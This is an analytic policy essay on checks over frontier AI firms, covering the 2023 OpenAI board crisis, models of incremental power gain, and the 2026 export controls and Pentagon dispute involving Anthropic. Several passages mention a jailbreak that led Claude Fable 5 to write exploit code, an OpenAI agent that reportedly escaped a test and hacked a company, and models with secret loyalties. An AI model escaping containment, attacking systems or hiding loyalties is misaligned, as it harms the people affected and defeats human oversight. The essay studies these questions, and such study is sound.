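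By the end of that day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The signatories alleged that the remaining executives had asked the board to resign so that a more qualified board could replace it, and that the directors had replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said publicly that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do all he could to reunite it.

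The other three directors at first resisted the pressure from staff and investors, but on 21 November the company agreed to rehire Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

In December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The previous board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

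WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized them for acting quickly and for failing to warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. These criticisms cast some doubt on the board's original claim that the dismissal followed a "deliberative review process", although WilmerHale found that the board's statement had accurately described its decision and reasons.

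OpenAI published only a summary of the review (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. The committee that commissioned the review also belonged to a board that existed because Altman had returned. The findings may still be right, and some of them favour the old directors, but this is a reason not to treat them as conclusive on whether he deserved to be removed.

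### Did the staff check the board or help an executive escape it?

On one reading, the employees checked a board that was misusing its power. Four directors had put the company's survival at risk without a full inquiry, and no formal body could overrule them, so the staff withdrew their cooperation from a decision they thought was reckless. They also asked for new independent directors, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, so they were not trying to free Altman from all supervision.

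On the other reading, the staff helped an executive escape the only body that could dismiss him. The directors had complained that he misled them, and a board cannot supervise someone who misleads it. Few employees could have known what evidence the directors had, because the directors had barely explained themselves. Many employees also had a financial interest in his return. And the staff went beyond refusing to work by demanding that the directors who had dismissed him resign.

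Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave this second reading some support. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses, and that former directors and executives described Altman as resisting the board's oversight. Sutskever said he had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Even Murati, who had worked for Altman's return, testified that he had sometimes deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

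None of this shows that Altman was attempting an illegitimate seizure. The directors may have had good reasons to distrust him and still have handled the dismissal badly. But the staff's method would have worked just as well for an executive who was attempting one, if he was popular and had a rich backer. The inquiry began 17 days after the decision to rehire him, so the staff and investors settled the question before anybody had investigated it.

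Requiring government approval might have had opposite effects, depending on which decisions it covered. If Altman's dismissal had needed approval, the directors would have had to assemble their evidence, which could have led to the fuller inquiry that WilmerHale found missing. But Altman would probably have learned of the plan and could have organized his supporters while still chief executive.

If Altman's reinstatement had needed approval instead, an agency could have kept him out of office until the inquiry ended. That would have fitted the distinction between the two kinds of act, because reinstatement restored his power. But the inquiry took three months, and most of the staff were threatening to leave within days. The agency could have blocked Altman's return to OpenAI, but it could not have stopped the employees from following him to Microsoft without power over Microsoft's hiring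 too.

### How an executive can gain authority one step at a time

Requiring consent for every power-enlarging act might seem to be enough, but a body that considers each expansion separately may end up approving all of them. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020), in *Executive Absolutism*, show how this could happen with an executive, such as a president, and a court. In their model, authority over a policy area runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and each period has three steps:

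1. The president and the court see how serious current circumstances are.
2. The president claims some level of authority.
3. The court upholds or overturns the claim.

If the court upholds the claim, the president keeps that authority permanently. If the court overturns it, the president keeps what earlier rulings allowed but can never gain more. The president always wants more authority. The court prefers a level κ in ordinary times, and a shock θ, such as a war, can raise or lower it. The court's loss in each period is the square of the distance between the president's authority and κ + θ. Both sides value the next period's results at a fraction β of this period's.

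Howell and colleagues show that a court facing a president who already has authority a will overturn a claim to complete authority only if

θ < ((1 + a)/2 − κ)/(1 − β).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and κ are both 0.3 and β is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.7. A shock of exactly 0.7 raises the court's preferred level to 1, so granting complete authority avoids a loss of 0.7² = 0.49 now. But the grant is permanent, and on average it adds 0.49 to the court's loss in every later period, which totals 0.49 after discounting. The court is therefore indifferent, and after any larger shock it would permanently grant the president complete authority.

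The president can also gain authority in ordinary times by claiming only a little more. Moving from 0.3 to 0.31 lowers the court's payoff by 0.01² = 0.0001 per period, or 0.0002 in total. If the court rejects the claim, the president's authority stays at 0.3 even in a catastrophe. Suppose the next period has a 0.01 chance of a shock of 3. If that shock came, being able to grant complete authority would be worth about 3.2 to the court, after subtracting later losses. Keeping that option is therefore worth about 0.016 today, roughly 80 times the loss from the small claim, so the court upholds the claim.

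The same reasoning applies to the next small claim. In every equilibrium of the basic model, the president's authority eventually approaches 1, although the court foresees this from the beginning. The court never overturns anything, because the president never asks for too much. The court can stop the president permanently, but this power is so drastic that the court prefers not to use it.

A milder penalty does not stop the president from gaining authority. In one extension, overturning a claim rules out only higher claims in future, so the president can still make smaller ones, yet the court always upholds some increase. Howell and colleagues show that the president ends up with complete authority if very patient or very impatient, but they cannot prove that this always happens. Elections stop the accumulation of authority only if the president is likely enough to lose office to fear what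 a successor would do with it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that authority is permanent. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that courts sometimes reverse themselves, and that assuming a court could take back even complete authority would rule out absolutism from the start. They cite research showing that American courts approve presidential actions in wartime that they would strike down in peacetime. This supports the assumption that emergencies make judges more permissive, but it does not show that authority grows without limit. In the published article, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) described the accumulation of authority as "often persistent", whereas in the working paper they had simply called it persistent.

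Insiders and officials could both use the same tactic on an AI firm. A chief executive might ask the board to let a small team use the strongest model without supervision for one urgent project, then for a second, and then for all urgent projects. An official might request access for one investigation and gradually extend it. Each time, the board would worry that refusing could leave the firm or the country helpless in an emergency.

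Unlike the court in the model, a board or an agency can make its approvals temporary. The Roman Republic set a similar limit when it appointed a dictator with extraordinary powers, usually for six months. But Howell and colleagues point out that Sulla abused the office and that Julius Caesar forced the Senate to make him dictator for life. An expiry date does little unless someone can still enforce it against the person whose powers have expired.

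### Consent to expand and freedom to halt

The arguments so far favour requiring every body's consent for acts that enlarge power and letting each body take protective acts alone. In the earlier example with four bodies, a usurper who needs consent from all four has a 0.0016 chance of getting it by capturing them. If any one body could grant the power, the chance would be 0.59. A right to halt also removes the permanence that drives the court's decisions in the model, because a body that can withdraw its approval later does not have to choose between granting and refusing a power forever.

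Requiring shared consent can block a necessary expansion of power in a real emergency. If each of the four bodies independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing such an expansion, the chance that at least one refuses is about 19%. *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (2023) observes that executives whose plans a legislature blocks typically ask for special powers. A few bad refusals would strengthen their case. A rule that covers only large increases in someone's power would cause fewer such conflicts than one that covers every important decision, but it would give insiders and officials a reason to split large increases into small ones. The rule should therefore count the total increase over a year or more.

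Letting any one of the four bodies halt work alone creates different problems. A captured body could stop the firm's work deliberately, perhaps to help a rival, and the chance that a usurper has captured at least one of them is 0.59. Halting a model can also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on it. The right to act alone achieves little if nobody obeys, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

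Time limits would reduce the damage from wrongful halts. Any one body might be able to halt a model or suspend an executive for a few days, but would need a second body's agreement to continue. On the earlier figures, the chance of a short wrongful halt would still be about 0.19, but the chance of a long one would be about 0.014. If a usurper had captured three of the four bodies, the fourth could still stop the usurper briefly and use the time to go to a court or the press. A body should not be able to repeat the same halt as soon as it expires, because a series of short halts would amount to a long one that no other body had approved.

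## How a power to block becomes a power to direct

Even a short halt can cost a firm a lot of money, so an official who can order one may be able to get something in return for lifting it. The head of state's subordinate in the earlier example did this by withholding approvals until the firm granted private access to its best system. An official who can do this has the power to direct the firm, although the legislature granted only the power to stop it.

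### When a firm gives in

Suppose an official threatens to block a model unless the firm makes a concession. Four quantities matter to the firm:

- L is what the firm loses if the official blocks the model.
- c is what the concession costs the firm.
- p is the chance of a block if the firm refuses.
- r is the chance of a block if the firm concedes.

If conceding guaranteed approval, r would be zero, and the firm would concede whenever c was less than pL, its expected loss from refusing. But the official might still find a safety problem, or might break the deal, so conceding only lowers the chance of a block from p to r. The firm therefore concedes when

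c < (p − r)L.

If the official looks only at the model's safety, an unrelated concession does not affect the decision, so p equals r and the official has no leverage, even if a block would ruin the firm. An official who never keeps a bargain has no leverage either, because the firm gains nothing by conceding.

For example, if a model earns $10 million a day and a block would last 60 days, L is $600 million. If p is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the firm would accept any concession that cost it less than 0.4 × $600 million = $240 million. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they vary.

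| Circumstances | L ($ million) | p − r | Concession limit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide discretion, no quick review | 600 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Clear criteria limit the official's discretion | 600 | 0.05 | 30 |
| A court ends the block after 10 days | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Clear criteria and a quick court | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Wide discretion, no quick review, double the daily earnings | 1,200 | 0.4 | 480 |

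The last row could describe a model just after launch, when rivals have nothing as good and every lost day is expensive. Urgency can also leave the chief executive to decide alone. If an official gives the firm an hour or two to answer, the board may not have time to meet and the lawyers may not have time to reach a judge.

Secrecy makes concessions cheaper for firms. A firm that openly gave a head of state's staff private access to its best model might lose customers and employees. If the deal would cost $300 million in public but $200 million in secret, a firm willing to lose at most $240 million would refuse the public deal and accept the secret one. Secrecy also makes it safer for an official to punish a firm for refusing, since outsiders cannot compare the decision with how the official treated other firms.

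The condition counts only the firm's costs. Giving a few officials private access might take $3 million of computing and staff time, however much harm they could do with it. Even with clear criteria and a quick court, a firm that cared only about money would agree, because the cost would be below its $5 million limit. These protections work less well against cheap demands than expensive ones, and some of the most dangerous demands may be cheap to meet.

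Blocking a model also creates problems for officials, since its users will complain and foreign competitors may gain. A firm that expects officials to back down will put p close to zero. Officials can reduce these problems by exempting the most important customers, who then have less reason to object, while the firm still loses most of its sales.

Insiders can also exploit such a bargain. A chief executive who feared dismissal might offer an official access to a model in return for help against the directors. The chief executive would get the benefit and the firm would bear any harm from the access, so the deal could go ahead even if it was bad for the firm.

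### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In June 2026 the US government used them to stop a firm from offering two AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

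Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

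On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says the department had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

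The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identifies two grounds. The first was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

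The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it a stretch to treat the exchange as a release of the technology. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, which Anthropic itself had often warned about.

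In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the remaining controls.

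### How good was the security case?

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls as a last resort when it refused. A senior official told Lawrence (2026) that the company's reaction to these concerns had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

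The concern was plausible. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model. If a jailbreak had unlocked those abilities in Fable 5, anyone with an account could have used them. Officials would then have had good reason to act before a public hearing and to keep the method secret.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak unlocked nothing of the kind. It tested several of its own older models and some from other companies, and reported that all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic chose and ran the tests, so they are not independent, but another laboratory with the Amazon report could repeat them.

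Katie Moussouris, an outside cybersecurity specialist, also doubted the danger. Anthropic gave her the Amazon research, and she concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports her view in an analysis that says the researchers asked the models to fix code containing known and deliberately planted flaws. Programmers do this every day to protect their software. Attackers could misuse the answers, but they could have got similar answers from models the government had not restricted.

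The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which weakens its account. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier in the year. His comment shows hostility towards the company, but it does not show that Lutnick acted for the same reason.

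The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. Anthropic says that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, and never genuinely sought its cooperation. If so, it could not have fixed the flaw in time and could have complied only by withdrawing Fable 5. It would then have lost much of what it lost from the block. In terms of the condition, c would have been close to L, so the firm would have had little to gain by conceding even if it expected officials to carry out their threat.

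### What the government got in return

To end the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. This part of the settlement fits the security explanation well, because the government had objected to a particular weakness and officials let the model return after the firm repaired it.

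But the settlement also covered models that did not yet exist. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". It had also agreed to look for security risks in the models and report malicious activity. The jailbreak was in Fable 5, so an agreement about later releases goes beyond fixing it.

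Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. It will also assign staff to work with government evaluators, promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

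Nobody outside the talks knows whether officials used the block to secure this influence. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's promises in the same letter that lifted the controls. Weeks offline would also have hurt the firm far more than a promise to cooperate. But Lutnick might have released Fable 5 once Anthropic repaired the flaw, even if the firm had promised nothing about future models. In that case, p and r were equal for that promise, and the block did not secure it.

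Anthropic might have agreed for other reasons. It had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it describes its commitments as a mix of that work and its own new proposals. Days before the order, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. If Anthropic already wanted closer cooperation, it would have needed little pressure to promise it.

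Amodei, however, had asked for a power with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, whereas Rozenshtein describes the June order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. A firm that supports a government veto in principle can still be bargaining under pressure when the government uses one without rules.

The government's leverage had limits too. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to maintain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The exemptions of 26 June eased one of these pressures by restoring Mythos 5 to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. Protecting those organisations justified the exemptions,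 which also made the rest of the block easier to sustain.

### OpenAI and the voluntary reviews

The controls probably affected firms that never received a letter. CNA reported that in June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

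Mayer Brown quotes a developer's announcement of 26 June that fits this account, but does not name the developer. The developer had told the government about its partners' participation, and called the restriction a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process for future releases. It described the delay as the best way to achieve wider availability.

No public order required OpenAI to do this. OpenAI may have agreed with officials about the danger, as Anthropic had also chosen to restrict Mythos 5. But OpenAI had just seen its competitor lose two models for two weeks, so it had reason to think refusing would be risky. Outsiders can't tell whether a firm complied because it was convinced or because it was afraid. An informal request also gives a court much less to review than a written order.

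Only weeks earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a formal system for such requests, in which AI companies and the government would cooperate voluntarily on the release of frontier models. CEPA describes it as a 30-day period in which agencies could examine the most advanced models before their public release, and argues that the action against Anthropic turned this voluntary review into required oversight. Mondaq's *License To Model* similarly refers to a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

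In the notation above, the June controls raised firms' estimates of p, the chance that officials would block a model whose maker did not cooperate. They may also have raised r. According to CEPA, the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, yet the firm lost the model three days after launching it. Firms have less reason to volunteer for a review that gives them little protection. Officials who want honest participation therefore need to make approval reasonably secure, while keeping the ability to act on new evidence.

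Pre-release review improves safety because evaluators may find a dangerous ability before criminals do. It also gives a few officials access to a model before anyone else outside the firm. Evaluators who use the model only for testing gain no power over the company. But if their superiors could take the model for other purposes, the review would provide the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for coups.

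### Emil Michael's warning

In October, an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 19 October). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, where he is responsible for the government's relationship with the AI laboratories and for how they report incidents.

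Michael's example was Anthropic, which he said had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and had come under export controls within two hours. His statement is strong evidence that at least one senior official regards the June action as a precedent other firms should remember. It is weaker evidence of what Lutnick intended in June, because Michael was speaking four months later.

How threatening the remarks were depends on what "cooperate" means. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* used the word in its headline and summary of the interview. If it means repairing dangerous models and reporting incidents, Michael was describing ordinary regulation, in which a firm that refuses to fix a hazard loses its permission to operate. But if it means doing whatever officials ask, a firm cannot know which refusals they will punish. Michael's promise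 that the president would act quickly on a "real issue" suggests the narrower meaning, but the government would decide which issues were real.

He also accused some companies of asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals would not do it first. This suspicion about insiders is reasonable, since a leading firm may profit from rules that hold its rivals back. The June case shows another opening for private interests, because the complaint that led to the controls came from Amazon, which sells competing AI models. Amazon also owned part of Anthropic and may simply have been worried, but a less scrupulous rival could make a similar complaint for its own advantage.

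### Cato's criticism and the law since June

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Michael's statement may be jawboning, in which officials use threats to get companies to do what the law does not require. Cato objects that no specific statute binds the executive, no threshold determines when the executive may act, and the executive need not publish its reasons or offer an appeal. A president could therefore punish a company for its political views and call the decision a safety measure.

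The objection about thresholds is convincing. Officials have not published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the controls. The need for speed may excuse an order without published reasons on the first evening, but it is a weaker excuse after two weeks, because by then officials could have explained the danger in general terms without revealing the method.

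Companies can turn to the courts, so Cato overstates the case when it suggests they cannot. The June letter did cite a statute, and a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). In August a federal judge also ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But that ruling came about six months after the designation it concerned, while the export controls lasted only 18 days. A firm that loses money every day may have to settle long before a court can help it.

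The government lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, and no court appears to have decided since whether remote access to a model is an export. This legal uncertainty slightly weakens the government's position, because a firm can hope to win in court. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that the resolution covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the threat of similar action against any laboratory's future models remains.

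Congress could give officials clearer powers. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. In July two House members, one from each party, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a technology company, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes. That incident is a better argument for an emergency power than the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the agent did real damage.

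Clarifying officials' power could reduce or increase their leverage, depending on what the statute says. If it stated what evidence they needed and what they could ask for, an unrelated concession would have less effect on their decision. But if it only confirmed that they could block any model they considered dangerous, it would remove the legal doubt that gives firms some hope of resisting.

### Leverage over releases and control of a firm

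The government influenced when Anthropic could release two models and who could use them, and gained a continuing role in later releases. But nobody seized the company in June 2026. Its founders, trustees and directors kept their positions, and there is no public evidence that officials received a secret copy of a model or a version that obeyed them. The main commitments are public, so legislators and journalists can object to them.

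A usurper would have to ask for much more than early testing. For example, they might ask the firm to give a model without safeguards to people who are not evaluators, and to keep this from the board. Directors and engineers would have stronger reasons to refuse that than to refuse cooperation on safety. The June case cannot show whether they would refuse, because officials are not known to have made such a request.

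The order's coverage of foreign employees is more worrying than the delay, because it cut off part of Anthropic's own staff from the models, including some of the researchers who might have repaired the flaw. Staff who cannot use a model cannot check whether someone has tampered with it. An official who wanted to hide a model's secret loyalty could use a nationality rule to decide who can look for it.

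The Commerce Department also did all this under existing export laws, so the danger from those powers does not count against a new law. But a new law would add to the danger if it created another licence that officials could withhold at their discretion, since they could trade their approval for access to a firm's models.

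## Firms as a check on the government

The leaders of a frontier AI firm may be among the few people able to refuse a government official. If a head of state wants a frontier model for spying on political opponents, the firm that makes it can decline to supply it, and officials then have to find another supplier or force the firm to comply. But an official who can hold up the firm's products has leverage over its leaders. A government veto over the firm's leadership or survival can therefore add a check on the firm's insiders while weakening a check on officials.

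### Counting the people who can refuse

Suppose officials need three groups to cooperate in unlawful surveillance: civil servants to run it, an AI firm's leaders to supply a model, and the firm's engineers to adapt it. No other supplier has a good enough model. A new law then requires the firm's chief executive to get approval every year from an agency that the head of state controls.

| Attempt | Who can refuse before the law | Who can refuse after the law |
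|---|---|---|
| Insiders try to seize the firm | Board, trust, staff (3) | Board, trust, staff, agency (4) |
| Officials demand unlawful surveillance | Civil servants, firm's leaders, engineers (3) | Civil servants, engineers (2) |

The agency does not count as a check on the surveillance, because it answers to the people who want it. The firm's leaders do not count either, because the agency can reject any chief executive who refuses to carry it out. A chief executive might still refuse and lose the job, so the count of veto players slightly overstates the loss of checks.

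Suppose officials have a 0.5 chance of winning over the civil servants, a 0.3 chance with the firm's leaders and a 0.5 chance with the engineers. If these are independent, the officials' chance of winning over all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. If the law raises their chance with the leaders to 0.9, their overall chance triples to 0.225.

In the earlier break-even example, an agency's veto cut the insiders' chance of seizing a firm from 0.045 to 0.009. If one law had both effects, and the two outcomes were equally harmful, the law would raise the overall risk if the chance of officials making such a demand was above about 0.24. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how much one trusts the current government and its successors.

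If obedient AI systems replaced the civil servants, as Forethought fears, only people at the firm could still refuse, and the officials' chance would double to 0.15 without the law and 0.45 with it. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson suggests in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that current law might allow military robots that follow only the head of state's instructions.

### How technology companies constrain surveillance

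Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who criticized the June export controls, had already studied how companies restrain officials. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, a 2018 article in the Stanford Law Review, he looked at companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold the data that police and intelligence agencies want. The agencies depend on these companies' cooperation, and the companies have both financial and ideological reasons to withhold it. He describes three ways in which they resist:

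- **Legal:** They refuse to cooperate voluntarily, hand over only what the law requires, and challenge demands in court.
- **Technical:** They design products that are hard to search, for example by encrypting data so that the company itself cannot read it.
- **Political:** They lobby legislators and try to turn public opinion against surveillance.

Apple used all three in 2016, when it fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

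Rozenshtein argues that this resistance also strengthens other checks on the executive. A company that insists on a court order brings in a judge, and one that complains publicly may bring in Congress. Departments responsible for trade or diplomacy may also object if surveillance is driving away American companies' foreign customers. A firm can therefore make abuse harder without winning every dispute itself.

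He also sees limits to this check, because companies can leave the public with a worse balance between safety, privacy and economic growth. They support self-government when they start a public debate or take a dispute to court, but they undermine it when they redesign a product so that officials cannot carry out lawful surveillance, as when encryption blocks lawful searches along with unlawful ones.

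AI firms can use the same methods, but they may know less about what officials are doing. A company that stores emails receives a request each time an agency wants them, but an AI firm may deliver a model once and never learn how the agency uses it.

### Why an AI firm may not see misuse

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that companies are poorly placed to police government use because their contracts often forbid them to keep any data and much military and intelligence work is secret. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do so instead. The remaining check is refusal by people inside the state, as when South Korean commanders disobeyed orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

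Evidence from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports the point about companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitor gave the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see those either. Anthropic's ban on certain uses was therefore only a contract term, and the company would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

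A firm can refuse the government more effectively before it delivers a model than after. The firm can decide what to train a model to do and whether to supply the next one, and officials who want the latest capabilities need the firm for each new model. This gives the firm some influence over future abuse, but very little over what officials do with a model they already have.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

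American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address".

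Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides described their intentions accurately, they disagreed more about who should set the limits than about any planned operation.

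Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

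Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but could not "in good conscience" give the access requested.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

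The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael had written a four-page memorandum to justify it, arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March he nevertheless emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

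### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. The first, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

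| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

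In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

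The government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials gave the company high-level security clearance and praised its work. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. This is good evidence that the criticism influenced the punishment, but the contract deadline fell at the same time, so the two motives are hard to separate.

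The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the statute does not require a bad motive.

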